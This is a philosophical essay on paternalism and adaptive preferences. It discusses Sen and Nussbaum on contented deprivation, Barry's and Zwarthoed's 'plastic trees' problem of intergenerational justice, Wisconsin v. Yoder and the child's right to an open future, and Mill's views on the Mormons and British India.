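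*The Standard of Living* (Sen 1985), a pair of lectures given at Cambridge, describes an underdog who comes to terms with inequality by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". Sen imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. He grants that the man's happiness is worth something, but denies that it is the only thing that matters. He also distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. People who have been beaten often enough lose the courage to want things they might still value on "serious and fearless reflection", so their lack of desire may show only that they have lost hope.

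Someone could criticize contentment without being a perfectionist. A perfectionist holds that health is good for the widow whatever she thinks, but Sen can appeal to what she would value if she were not afraid of disappointment. Because that standard is her own, a liberal who would never rank one pursuit above another, such as algebra above counting grass, could still say that her satisfaction does not settle how well her life is going.

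Nussbaum (2001) took up the subject in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, a contribution to a symposium on Sen's philosophy. Baber quotes her account of some severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme set out to raise their consciousness. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. It is natural to think the women had in some sense wanted clean water all along, and that the programme helped them recognise a wish they already had.

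Nussbaum says, however, that the programme took a normative approach, based on an idea of good human functioning. Organizers with a different idea might have led the women towards different demands. What a person would value on fearless reflection can depend on who helps her reflect and what that person shows her, so an outsider's view of the good life may influence her through the choice of questions.

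Adaptation is also too common to be a fault in itself. A girl who hopes to become a concert pianist finds at fifteen that she is not good enough, takes up teaching, and comes to love it so much that she no longer wants the concert career. Her preference has adjusted to what she could get, quite possibly without any plan, but few people would call it deformed. To explain why the widow's case is worse, we naturally say that she has gone without something nobody should have to go without, and this is a judgment about what is good for people.

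Serene Khader openly relies on a modest perfectionism in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She thinks we should worry about a preference when it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions hostile to that flourishing, and the person would probably give it up in better conditions. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* explains that Nussbaum also starts from a list of things every human being should be able to do and be, and invites people from other cultures to revise it. Such a standard is easy to defend in the widows' case, since hardly anyone needs persuading that it is bad to be ill. It is much harder to defend when people are healthy and well fed and the critic thinks they lack great art.

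### Two kinds of autonomy

Suppose a doctor examines one of the widows, finds that she is anaemic, explains the treatment and offers it free. She declines, saying that she is well enough and that the medicine should go to somebody who matters more. Should the doctor accept this as her decision?

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, defended an idea of autonomy as sovereignty, on which the doctor should accept the woman's refusal of treatment. A competent adult has the final say over her own body and life, just as a country keeps its right to govern itself despite a sad history or foolish policies. Feinberg requires that a choice be voluntary enough to count as hers, so the doctor may ask whether she understands the treatment and whether anybody is threatening her. Once he is satisfied that her refusal is voluntary enough, he may not override it on the grounds that she would have wanted something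 else if people had treated her better as a child.

Others treat autonomy as something a person achieves, so they need to know how her preference came about. John Christman asks whether she would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had paid attention to it and reflected on it without distortion. Other writers look at the options a person had, and Raz requires an adequate range of valuable ones. A widow who had learned from childhood that a widow's needs come last, and who had nowhere else to go, probably fails both tests. On this view, her refusal reflects how other people have shaped her, and the doctor does not fully respect her autonomy merely by accepting it.

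The two views differ more on whether her refusal has the authority of an autonomous choice than on what the doctor may do. If her refusal is not fully autonomous, he has a reason to come back next week, to talk to her without her in-laws in the room, and to tell her that other widows have accepted the treatment. He still has no right to hold her down, since that would do little to make her more autonomous. Feinberg's view would also allow most of these steps, as long as the doctor stopped when she had heard enough.

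A survey answer is also different from a refusal. The widow who told an interviewer that her health was good was describing herself, and her right to decide how to live gives her no special authority on whether she was anaemic. Someone who takes a strict view of that right can still think she was wrong about her health.

Christman's test can also support contentment. A widow might learn exactly how her community taught her to expect little, think it over for a year in a place where she could have stayed, and go home because she admires the austerity of a widow's life. Her preference would then be autonomous by his standard, however bad it was for her health. People can form their preferences in the way such an account requires and still not want what a perfectionist thinks they should. A critic may reply that the widow's upbringing also shaped how she reflected. That may be true, but the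 critic's upbringing may have done the same, in which case the objection may count against the critic's autonomy as well.

### What consent can excuse

David Enoch, who writes on false consciousness from a liberal point of view, argues that the origin of a preference affects what other people may do in reliance on it. A wife might agree to do nearly all the housework because she grew up in a society that unjustly denied women any other role. She understands the arrangement, and nobody threatens her. Enoch argues that her preference is still less than autonomous because injustice helped to cause it, so her consent does less to make the arrangement acceptable. On this account, we can find fault with her consent without deciding whether housework belongs in a good life, but we do need a view about justice, which liberals think they may rely on.

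Enoch's argument applies mainly to the husband, who can no longer defend the arrangement simply by saying that his wife agreed to it. Her weak consent does not transfer authority over her life to anyone else, so it does not entitle a neighbour to break up the marriage or an official to assign him the dishes against her wishes. In the widows' case, the argument counts against relatives who gave a widow less food and pointed to her lack of complaint.

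Relatives like these may benefit from such contentment in another way, which Sen describes in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*. He treats a household as a group whose members gain by cooperating but have opposed interests in how to divide what they produce. A member who attaches little value to her own well-being tends to get a smaller share. She then has less education or less chance of earning, which weakens her position the next time the household divides what it produces. Her low expectations are therefore both a result of her deprivation and one of its causes. Sen writes that acute inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived".

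He gives two contrasting examples. In Narsapur, Maria Mies studied women who made lace at home for the world market. Their employers treated the work as something housewives did in their spare time, and the women came to see it that way too, so they could not bargain for a fair wage. In Allahabad, Zarina Bhatty studied women who made cheap cigarettes. Most had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it, and most said their families treated them better because of what they earned. Many wanted a recognized economic role. Women with a stronger sense of their own worth may have been more likely to seek work, so the second example does not prove that earning changed their outlook, but it suggests that people can come to expect more without a philosopher telling them what is wrong with their outlook.

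### Whether the diagnosis is an insult

The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar objects that Western writers tend to suspect adaptive preferences in women abroad who disagree with them, and then feel free to dismiss what these women say. These writers seldom ask whether their own comfort has shaped what they want. An outsider who regards a woman's preferences as symptoms may also see little point in asking her about them before deciding what to do for her.

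Baber raises a similar objection about Jayamma, a labourer Nussbaum describes. Jayamma hauls bricks at a kiln that pays women less than men for heavier work and denies them promotion. According to Nussbaum, she did not protest or waste energy on being upset, and she seemed to lack the sense that this treatment wronged her. Baber calls this highly speculative and says that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what she believed her rights were. Baber thinks Jayamma's preferences are in good order and the problem is her terrible options. On this account, Jayamma saw what happened to other women like her, concluded correctly that she could not get a better job, and saved herself the frustration. She would take a better job at once if offered one.

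Baber mentions a woman who stays with an abusive husband because she would otherwise be homeless, and who is right to think that homelessness would be worse. If a charity decided that her wish to stay was a product of oppression and moved her out without finding her a home, it would leave her with the outcome she feared most. A reformer who starts from her reasons, or Jayamma's, is more likely to begin by adding an option.

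Baber only partly avoids the insult, however. She defines a person's preferences as what that person would choose after due deliberation with all the relevant information, and adds that people can be mistaken about their own preferences. By this definition, the women in Andhra Pradesh preferred clean water before they asked for it. That description is kinder than "deformed", but it lets an outsider claim to know what a woman really prefers when she says otherwise. A reformer could use Baber's terms as easily as Nussbaum's to justify ignoring her.

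A better reply to Jaggar is that we can doubt a preference and still consult the person who has it. Khader treats a diagnosis of adaptive preference as a suspicion to examine with the people concerned, who may have good reasons that an outsider missed. Rosa Terlazzo has likewise looked for an account of adaptive preferences that respects the people who have them. Sen warns that writers on development may see a woman as a "patient" when she is also an agent who can change her situation.

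One way to do this, in the fable's terms, is to lower the branch and see whether the fox jumps. A free clinic with private examinations would have told us more about the widows than another questionnaire, without overruling anyone. But telling people about grapes they still cannot reach may only make them unhappy, and Baber ranks having no grapes and feeling frustrated as the fox's worst outcome. Nussbaum reports that the women's discontent went "way up" after the programme, so whether the programme did them good depends partly on whether anyone ever supplied the water.

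### A contented society with plenty

Everyone in a society like Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia is healthy, rich and free, so it has no malnourished widows or brick kilns. A critic might still suspect its people of having adapted their preferences to a small life if they had no interest in mathematics, serious music or exploring the galaxy.

Much of the case against the widows' contentment does not apply to people in a contented future. Sen's satisfied man is doing badly because he is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, and these people are none of those things. Khader's diagnosis requires a failure of basic flourishing, which is hard to find in a society where people have health, friends and an education. Enoch's requires that injustice helped form the preference. A society could have become rich through injustice, as many have, but if this one did not, its members' consent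 to their way of life is as good as anyone's. Elster's mechanism may still apply, since people can stop wanting things that are out of reach even when they have plenty of everything else, but the example of the girl who became a teacher shows that this alone is no reason for concern.

The critic may mean that people in a contented society have too narrow a range of options. Rich people might have many varieties of the same few pleasures but nobody to teach their children the violin. But every society lacks countless options, and lacking violins is worse than lacking push-pin only if violins are more worth having, so the critic again needs a perfectionist judgment. Liberal Currents describes Rutger Claassen's attempt to rely on very little perfectionism. He would have the state secure only "navigational agency", meaning people's ability to choose which social practices to join or leave and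 to settle conflicts between them on their own terms. A contented society whose members chose to keep their way of life would meet this standard, but only if they could leave it for another.

Missing information is a different fault, which the critic can identify without ranking anything. In Baber's example, a student chooses Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit, which she would have preferred. She has missed something by her own standard, whether or not Sanskrit is the nobler language, and all she needs is a course catalogue. Many people might be in her position in a society that had forgotten its music. But no school can teach everything, so someone still has to decide which forgotten things are worth teaching. Rulers who hide information, as Mond hides *Othello*, also wrong the people they hide it from, even if none of them would have enjoyed the play.

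Deliberate shaping by those in power is more serious than either, because it corrupts the judgment people would use to assess their options and information. The Deltas could learn about every alternative and still want soma. Those who shape people this way cannot cite their satisfaction as a defence, any more than the husband can cite his wife's consent. Parents and teachers also shape children, but a good teacher equips her pupils to disagree with her later. The recordings that taught the Deltas to love their caste were meant to prevent such disagreement. Prosperity does not answer this objection, because a ruler can condition well-fed people as easily as hungry ones.

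A society that drifted into contentment has no such rulers, and its critic can make available what she thinks people are missing. She could open a free music school, advertise it widely, and keep it open for a hundred years. If the classrooms fill up, she was right that people had been missing something by their own standards, and she has found this out without overruling anyone. If hardly anyone comes, she can wonder whether a century was long enough or whether people needed to hear music earlier in life. Those doubts are reasonable at first, but if she explains away every empty classroom like this, no behaviour could count against her view. She would do better to say openly that a life without music is poorer even for people who have heard it and do not care for it.

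## Future people who do not miss real trees

In the early 1970s, Los Angeles County officials put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along the middle of a major boulevard, where construction had left too little soil for living trees. The trees had plastic leaves and branches wired to plumbing pipes, and they stood in concrete planters. Vandals tore some of them down, and the county stopped adding more. Laurence Tribe, a legal scholar, tells the story in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974). He worried less about the boulevard than about an article in the journal *Science* that found little wrong with such trees.

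In *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973), Martin Krieger argued that people learn to want rare landscapes, partly from advertising, and that public policy could teach them to want landscapes that are cheap to supply. Sagoff observes in *On Preserving the Natural Environment* that, on this reasoning, plastic trees could replace even the redwoods. Some biologists think that humans have an innate attraction to living things, which would limit what such teaching could achieve. But Zwarthoed reports in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* that the evidence so far better supports an innate fear of plants and animals, and that culture and education shape people's taste for nature.

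Tribe replied that choices about nature change people's wants as well as serving them, so an analyst can't treat those wants as a fixed target. If policy only has to satisfy wants, and education can remove every want that plastic leaves unmet, no argument for living trees remains. Tribe thinks free people choose what to want, and need reasons beyond their present wants to do so. He therefore asks whether we want our descendants to live in a plastic world and enjoy it, which makes their enjoyment part of what we have to judge.

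Tribe's own remedy was to recognize obligations to nature itself, perhaps by giving natural objects legal rights. Someone who keeps a forest for the forest's sake makes no claim about what is good for her grandchildren, so the charge of paternalism does not apply to her. But she has not shown that they would be worse off without the forest.

In *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, Brian Barry (1997) imagined people who had learned to enjoy walking on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sang overhead. He wrote that if such people never longed for living plants and animals, "something horrible would have happened" to them. Their contentment could not reassure him, because their lack of any sense of loss was part of what horrified him. His reaction is surprising because he defended neutrality.

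Zwarthoed turns Barry's remark into a more exact case. In it, earlier generations have irreversibly wiped out all non-human life, though the sky, soil and seas remain. Technology supplies synthetic protein and absorbs carbon. People are at least as well off materially as today's Western middle class, and they satisfy their preferences as fully as they would have among living trees.

### Shaping preferences and overruling them

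Suppose a council controls the last forest and decides to keep it because its members think life among living things is better. They know that if they cut it down, people a century later would be happy with plastic trees. A critic calls the council paternalistic, but it is hard to say whom it has treated paternalistically, because the people who would have grown up loving plastic trees exist only in the future it prevented.

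Shaping a preference means influencing what a person comes to want, rather than overruling what they already want. In *Brave New World*, the Savage overrules the Deltas, but most readers think the technicians who shaped the Deltas by conditioning them as infants did the greater wrong. So shaping people can be wrong even when it overrules nobody, though "paternalism" may be the wrong name for it.

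Shaping later generations' tastes is often better described as greed than as paternalism. Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, examines theories on which we owe later generations only the satisfaction of their preferences. Such a theory permits, and may even require, a generation to give its children tastes that take few resources to satisfy. The parents could then use up the forests and fisheries themselves. Parents who did this for their own benefit would not be paternalists, but their children could still complain of unfair treatment.

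The choice may also determine who is born. Felling a continent's forests would change where people live and whom they meet, so within a few generations different people would exist. Gosseries and Meyer, in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*, explain why this threatens the idea that we can harm future people, if harming someone means making that same person worse off than she would otherwise have been. A woman in the plastic world would not have been better off with the forest, because she would not have existed. This weakens Barry's claim that something horrible has happened to her. It also weakens the charge of paternalism against a council that keeps the forest, since the council has not replaced her judgment with its own. Anyone who thinks the choice still matters has to compare the two kinds of life, regardless of who lives them.

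### Two satisfied populations

Judging plans by whether future people will be content gives the council a reason to fit people's tastes to their surroundings, but no reason to prefer one set of surroundings to another. The council could fell the forest and raise children to be happy with substitutes, or keep it and raise children to love it. It could also fell the trees, supply no substitutes, and raise children to admire bare rock. All three plans pass because they produce satisfied people. A plan fails only when tastes and surroundings don't match, as when the council fells the forest but teaches children to love birdsong.

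The council might look for the plan that would satisfy people most, but in Zwarthoed's case the plans would satisfy people equally. Where satisfaction would differ, this rule favours whichever population is easiest to please. People can be very content with mediocre circumstances, as Moorhouse and MacAskill pointed out about engineered wants.

In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist examines the same difficulty within a single life. He asks what a person should do if she knows that marrying would make her prefer being single, and that staying single would make her prefer being married. The council is in a better position, since each of its plans produces people who prefer what they get. But in both cases, the preferences that were supposed to guide the choice depend on it.

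Bykvist concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. He is writing about one person choosing for herself, but if we extend his point to generations, the pity that forest-lovers would have felt for the plastic-tree people is no evidence that those people live badly, so Barry's horror counts for somewhat less. The plastic-tree people's disgust at mud and insects is likewise no evidence against life in the forest. The remaining evidence is what each population thinks of its own life, and both think well of it.

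There may be a worse problem than a tie. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we risk incoherence if we say both that desires determine what is good for us and that preferences determine what is better for us. Suppose, in a variation on the council's choice, that people in the forest like it but would like a plastic world even more, while people in the plastic world dislike it but would dislike a forest even more. Everybody in either world then prefers plastic, so the plastic world is better for them. But the people in the plastic world dislike it, so the better world is bad for them, while the worse world, the forest, is good for the people who live there because they like it.

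Zwarthoed cites Bykvist's chapter *Preference Formation and Intergenerational Justice* (2009) for the worry that educators could teach children to adjust their desires to worthless circumstances. She says that no purely subjective account of well-being can accommodate this worry. That seems right, because on such an account, circumstances that satisfy the children are not worthless. Anyone who shares the worry needs a standard that does not depend on what the children learn to want. The widows in Bengal raised a similar problem, but a doctor could have checked their health. Checking health does not help here, because the plastic-tree people are well.

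### What earlier generations owe

An anti-paternalist can accept all this and still object to the council's reason for keeping the forest, saying that earlier generations have no right to impose their tastes on later ones. Barry himself thought it would be "presumptuous" and unfair to pre-empt later people's choices, even if everyone alive today agreed on what a good life contains. On Zwarthoed's reading, a generation that left only the resources for its preferred way of life would fail to respect its successors' ability to choose and revise theirs.

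The anti-paternalist objection is a good one against leaving later people nothing but forest, but it is stronger against leaving them none. Clark (2020), in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, imagines a community with a hundred acres of woodland that votes to replace one acre with a basketball factory and, the next year, another with a museum. Nobody is likely to pull the factory down to replant the trees, and people who grow up with fifty acres treat fifty as normal. She cites Elizabeth Ellis's observation that developers win permanently while conservationists win only for the time being. A council that keeps its forest imposes less on later people than one that fells it, because later people can still choose to fell a forest they inherit.

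The anti-paternalist may add that earlier generations know less than later ones. We cannot predict what people will be able to build in three hundred years, or what they will enjoy. Gosseries and Meyer note, however, that later generations are ignorant about earlier times too, because people tend to know more about their own time than about the remote past or future. The plastic-tree people would know far more than we do about simulated landscapes but less about woods, which they could only read about. Their knowledge is a reason not to plan their lives in detail, but only a weak reason to trust their indifference to woods they have never seen.

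Her best answer is Barry's, that we owe later people open options rather than any particular way of life. This seems to let her condemn the plastic world without claiming that birdwatching is better than computer games.

### Whether open options is a perfectionist ideal

It is hard to say what makes one set of options more open than another. If we count options, a world that loses a species of warbler and gains a vaccine against the common cold has lost one option and gained another. Counting also treats trivial choices, such as whether to brush one's teeth before or after a shower, as equal to the choice of a career. We could instead value a set of options by the one people like best, but that standard again depends on satisfying preferences, and the plastic world meets it. A prudent ancestor might leave many options because she cannot tell which her descendants will prefer. Zwarthoed replies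 that if their tastes will adapt to whatever she leaves, one option would be enough.

Clark looks for an answer within liberal neutrality. She finds that Barry's world is not unjust under standard liberal theories, since its people can have equal liberties and fair shares of income. She thinks liberals who hold these theories misunderstand their own ideal, which is that people should be able to lead lives of their own design. Hardly anybody lives as a samurai now, but a determined person could still make the swords and try, whereas nobody could be a birdwatcher if there were no birds. Clark argues that a generation that makes a way of life impossible has not been neutral, because it has decided in advance how its successors may live.

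Clark's argument avoids ranking birdwatching above anything else, but it needs some way to tell one way of life from another. If "being outside" counts as a way of life, it is almost impossible to destroy, but if skiing on real snow at one particular resort counts, every warm winter threatens an injustice. Clark suspects that the right view lies somewhere between these and leaves open where. It is hard to see how anyone could settle that without deciding which losses matter, and perfectionism offers a way to decide.

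Zwarthoed takes her standard from Raz's account of autonomy. Raz gives two examples of people with inadequate options. A man trapped in a pit has enough to eat but only trivial choices, and a woman on an island with a fierce animal can think of nothing but escaping it. Raz's test of variety also requires that people have options that let them use all the capacities humans have an innate drive to use, including their bodies, senses, affections and imagination, and that they be free to leave any of these undeveloped.

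The plastic world might pass this test, since it has gyms, games, art and mathematics. Zwarthoed therefore takes the test to require that people can develop these capacities fully if they wish. She suggests that living things help in a way that artefacts cannot, because they are complex and nobody designed them. Her evidence for this is modest. In one experiment, students proofread better after spending time in a nature reserve than in a city or relaxing indoors, but she acknowledges that an artificial environment might have the same effect. The studies also compare people who see more or less nature in a world that has plenty of it, so they don't show how people would do in a world without it.

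Whatever the evidence shows, the open-options standard is perfectionist, because it applies a view about which human capacities matter to people who may not want to develop them. The neutral alternative is Rawls's interest in being able to revise one's view of the good, but the plastic-tree people do not want to revise theirs, and it would be a perfectionist claim to say that the ability is good for them anyway. Open options is still an unusually undemanding perfectionist ideal, because it lets people ignore every option they have. An anti-paternalist can reasonably adopt it, but then she can no longer object to the council merely for relying on a standard that later people might not share.

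Zwarthoed cannot keep an option open for future people without influencing their tastes. Suppose the council fells the forest but stores the seeds, so that anyone who wants trees can plant them. Zwarthoed answers that planting something one has never seen is a different choice from enjoying an existing wood, and that people would be less willing to make it. Leaving them free not to plant might therefore reduce their autonomy. If she is right, the council has to keep some living woods, and children who play in them will probably grow fond of them.

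Zwarthoed's paper on cheap tastes leads to a similar demand from the opposite starting point. She thinks parents may teach their children to be happy with little, provided that the children grow up able to examine and revise what they learned. Nobody could require more, since a small child cannot choose her first tastes autonomously. But these children may come to want expensive things, and being able to revise their tastes is little use if their parents have used up whatever they might want instead. So a generation may raise its children to be content with plastic trees only if it also leaves them some real ones.

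### When the people exist and object

Now suppose the council did fell the forest, and a century later a woman who has read about woods wants to rip up the astroturf and plant birches from the stored seeds. Her neighbours like the astroturf and tell her to leave it alone. She may believe exactly what the forest's defenders on the council believed, and all of them may have been right. The council could legitimately have guided future tastes by acting on that belief, because it had to do something with the forest, and any choice would shape people who had no tastes yet. But if the woman acted on it, she would be interfering with living people by taking away something they value, over their objections.

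The change is gradual because generations overlap, and the people whom one generation guides as children are its fellow citizens twenty years later. If the council bans felling for ever, it overrules no unborn person when it passes the law, but an official who enforces the law in a hundred years will overrule everyone who wants to build. Gosseries and Meyer trace this problem to the eighteenth century, when Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine argued with Edmund Burke about whether one generation can fairly give later ones a constitution. Planting a forest is easier to defend than protecting it permanently by law, because without such a law, those who inherit the trees can choose to cut them down.

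The neighbours' objection protects only their own streets and lives, and they stand towards their grandchildren as the council once stood towards them. Clark argues that a generation could unanimously give up space exploration to build basketball courts, since the next could reverse the decision, but that even a unanimous vote would not entitle it to permanently destroy what a way of life depends on. So the neighbours may refuse to have the birches, but they may not burn the seeds. If the woman stopped them from burning the seeds, she would be overruling living people for the sake of people who do not exist yet, which would need a justification but would not be paternalism.

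## The Amish, the Mormons and who may overrule a community

A woman who wants to replace her neighbours' astroturf with birches has little claim to overrule them, though she may have a stronger claim on behalf of their grandchildren. The U.S. Supreme Court settled a real dispute of this kind in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three fathers in Green County had broken a Wisconsin law that required children to attend school until 16. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller belonged to the Old Order Amish, Christians who farm and live apart from the modern world, and Adin Yutzy belonged to a related church. After the eighth grade, they kept Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both 15, and Vernon Yutzy, 14, at home. A county court fined each father five dollars.

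Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer suggested a compromise that Pennsylvania already used. Amish teenagers there spent three hours a week with an Amish teacher, studying subjects such as English and mathematics. Otherwise they worked on the family farm and kept a journal. Wisconsin's superintendent of schools rejected the plan because it was not "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling.

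The Amish accepted the first eight grades of school, since their children had to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it taught competition and worldly success at the age when Amish children needed to learn to enjoy physical labour and prepare for adult baptism. John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish society, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Amish church community in the United States. Much of the dispute was about who would influence teenagers while they were still forming their preferences.

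The Amish said their way of life had not fundamentally changed for centuries, which makes them about as close as modern America comes to a contented society that has stopped developing. A perfectionist might still admire their lives, which are full of work, faith and mutual help. The judges had to decide whether Wisconsin had the standing to interfere with those lives, which did not require deciding how good they were.

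### Why the fathers won

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that only interests "of the highest order" can override a sincere religious practice. Wisconsin argued that education prepares citizens for democracy and makes them self-reliant. Burger accepted both aims but thought one or two more years of school would do little for either. The Amish had supported themselves in America for more than 200 years. The Amish in Green County had no known criminals, nobody on public assistance and nobody out of work. Burger also found no sign that leaving school early harmed the children's health.

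This reasoning would give much less protection to the people of a contented future. Burger relied on how productive and law-abiding the Amish were, so a community of contented idlers would have had a weaker case. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, called the Amish record "quite irrelevant" because members' behavior doesn't affect whether their faith counts as a religion. Burger also limited the exemption to religious belief, so the Amish would have lost if they had rejected modern values on philosophical and personal grounds, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond. Douglas objected to this limit too, and an anti-paternalist should agree, since a person's claim to run her own life doesn't depend on believing in God.

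Justice Byron White joined the majority but found the question close. He thought Wisconsin had a legitimate interest in preparing children for lives other than their parents', because some of them might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers. He sided with the fathers because eight years of school had already given the children most of that preparation. He would have considered it "a very different case" if the group had refused all schooling.

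The justices also disagreed about how many people leave the Amish. Burger saw no specific evidence of losses, while Douglas cited a rate of 30 per cent in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. A high rate would help both sides' arguments. If many people leave, that suggests the adults who stay could have left too, which gives their way of life more authority as a choice. But it also means that many Amish children will need an education for life outside the community.

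### What the children wanted

Douglas mainly objected that the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and ignored the children's. He wrote that a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer" and would have to break with the Amish to do it. Frieda Yoder had testified that her religion was the only reason she was not in school, so he agreed that her father should win. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for their views, and Douglas wanted new hearings for them. He noted that a 1968 survey had found only 256 school-age Amish children in the state.

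Burger answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed they were keeping any child at home against her will. He left open what a court should do if a child wanted to go to school. This is a fair answer to the case as Wisconsin argued it, but it treats a child's silence as agreement.

Frieda testified with her father on trial, after a childhood that had prepared her to give that testimony, so it is open to some of the same doubts as the Bengal widows' reports of good health. If she had said that she wanted to go to school, her answer would have been very hard to explain away, because everything around her discouraged it. Dissent from inside a close community is usually better evidence than assent, so there is good reason to ask children what they want even if most will repeat what their parents think.

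Burger also warned that a state which "saves" a child from her parents with two more years of school will largely determine her religious future. Stolzenberg, in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, describes a similar complaint from fundamentalist Christians. Courts tell them that exposure to other ways of life only leaves a child freer to choose, but these parents regard that freedom as the injury. They are right that such schooling is not neutral. But a child who stays on the farm is also influenced by others, so the complaint cannot show that her parents' influence should prevail.

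### How open a child's future has to be

Joel Feinberg, who compared a person's authority over her life to a country's sovereignty, wrote about *Yoder* in a 1980 essay that introduced "the child's right to an open future". He argued that children have "rights-in-trust", which they cannot use until they are older but which others can violate before then. A two-month-old cannot walk down the street, for example, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to do so. Similarly, an education that fits a child only for Amish farming closes off engineering and medicine before she is old enough to consider them.

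Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, reports with some puzzlement that Feinberg agreed with White, though one would expect him to side with Douglas. Feinberg's reason was that the two extra years of school mattered little to the children and possibly a great deal to the survival of the sect. Bandman doubts that they matter so little to the children, since few people get to college without the ninth and tenth grades, and he asks how many who leave after the eighth ever go back. Feinberg's conclusion depends on that number, which neither his principle nor Bandman's criticism provides.

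Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that the right itself does not help explain what parents owe their children. If it requires parents to keep as many options open as possible, it is absurdly strict. Millum imagines a popular sect that admits only people baptized as infants. A father who refuses a free baptism for his daughter permanently closes an option to her, but he hardly violates her rights. If the right requires only a reasonable range of options, we need some other principle to tell us which options matter. Defenders of the forest had the same trouble saying which ways of life they owed to later generations.

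Millum also finds the example of the legs misleading. Cutting off an infant's legs violates her present right to her own body and destroys a capacity, whereas the Amish close off options. On the weakest reading, the right to an open future protects only a child's development into someone able to make her own decisions. Huxley's hatcheries would violate even this right. Millum thinks few philosophers would dispute such a right, so it cannot settle their arguments about schooling.

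Amish parents can meet that standard. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that they too want their children to live by values the children hold as their own. So critics of Amish schooling cannot just appeal to the value of living by one's own convictions. They have to argue that the children should know something about alternatives, and say how much. That seems a reasonable demand, but it justifies the state only in claiming part of the school week, not in deciding which life a child should choose.

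### Leaving

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas's case for letting communities govern themselves relies on adults being able to leave. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton 2003), a review of his book *The Liberal Archipelago*, reports his view that minority groups should get no special rights but may run themselves as illiberally as they like, because members who dislike it can leave. His earlier article, *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (Kukathas 1992), takes up the thesis that if there are any moral rights, there is at least one natural right, the equal right of everyone to be free. On this view, a community's authority comes from the individuals who associate in it and lasts only while they are willing to stay.

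A right to leave appeals to anti-paternalists because a dissatisfied member can decide for herself, and nobody else has to judge how good the community is. She can also leave without persuading a majority, which she would have to do to reform the community.

How much the right to leave is worth depends on who is leaving and where she could go, as the record of a later chapter by Kukathas (2013), *Exit, freedom and gender*, shows. A young Amish carpenter can find work in the next town, but a mother of seven with eight years of schooling might lose her children, her home and everyone she knows. If the community also kept her from learning that other people live differently, it would not need to force her to stay.

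A guarantee of exit therefore seems to require some education, but Kukathas thinks outsiders have no right to set schooling standards for such groups. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, sees a related difficulty in the position of Will Kymlicka, who defends the endorsement constraint. Kymlicka objects when a sect withdraws its children from school so that the wider society won't tempt them. Halley replies that every policy that preserves a culture through its children does the same. That is partly right, but the policies differ in how hard they make it to leave. For example, a school that teaches in Welsh can keep the language alive and still prepare its pupils to live elsewhere.

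### Mill and the Mormons

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defended the Mormons, who had fled west to Utah after a mob killed their church's founder, Joseph Smith. He harshly criticized the polygamy they practised there, which he thought chained one half of the community and freed the other half from its obligations. When another writer proposed a "civilizade" to stamp it out, Mill agreed that polygamy was a step backwards for civilization but denied that "any community has a right to force another to be civilized."

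Mill had a low opinion of Mormon polygamy, but he denied that outsiders had the standing to suppress it as long as three conditions held. The Mormons must not attack other nations, they must let anyone who is dissatisfied leave freely, and the people who suffer under their laws must not have asked other communities for help. Outsiders could still send missionaries to preach against polygamy.

Mill's third condition is the least satisfactory. A wife with no money, hundreds of miles from the nearest American town outside Utah, could not easily ask anyone for help, so her silence would prove little. Mill does not say what outsiders may do once one wife asks for help. Her request would surely allow them to help her get away, but it would not obviously allow them to dissolve the marriages of women who wanted to stay.

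The United States suppressed polygamy, and in 1879 the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of Mormons who practised it. Utah was American territory, so the government was not the unconnected outsider Mill had in mind. Douglas predicted that *Yoder*'s broad protection for religious conduct would eventually lead the Court to overrule the 1879 decision, but it has not done so.

### The exception for "barbarians"

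Elsewhere in *On Liberty*, Mill says that his principle does not apply to children or to "backward" societies, whose people he compares to children. He considers despotism a legitimate way to govern barbarians if it aims to improve them and succeeds. In his view, liberty becomes appropriate once people can improve through free and equal discussion.

Mill had a professional interest in this exception. From 1823 to 1858 he worked in London for the East India Company, which governed much of India. When Parliament moved to take over the Company's powers, he drafted its defence of its record. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, published in the same year as *On Liberty*, he wrote that barbarians have no rights as a nation except the right to treatment that will fit them to become one. He defended the British annexation of the kingdom of Oudh as a duty that Britain had been slow to perform. Mill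 therefore accepted forced improvement for the people of Oudh but not for the Mormons.

This was hard to justify by Mill's own test. In 1823, the year Mill joined the Company, the Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy petitioned against its new restrictions on the press in Calcutta. Roy had already argued in print against the burning of widows. A society where people argue publicly about such things is evidently capable of free discussion, yet the government that claimed to be preparing it for liberty was restricting that discussion.

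Mill's exception had no safeguard against this. The rulers themselves judged whether Indians were ready for liberty and whether British rule was improving them. Mill did not require that Indians be free to leave, as he had for the Mormons, or that they have a right of appeal. Britain still governed Bengal during the famine of 1943 and did not leave India until 1947.

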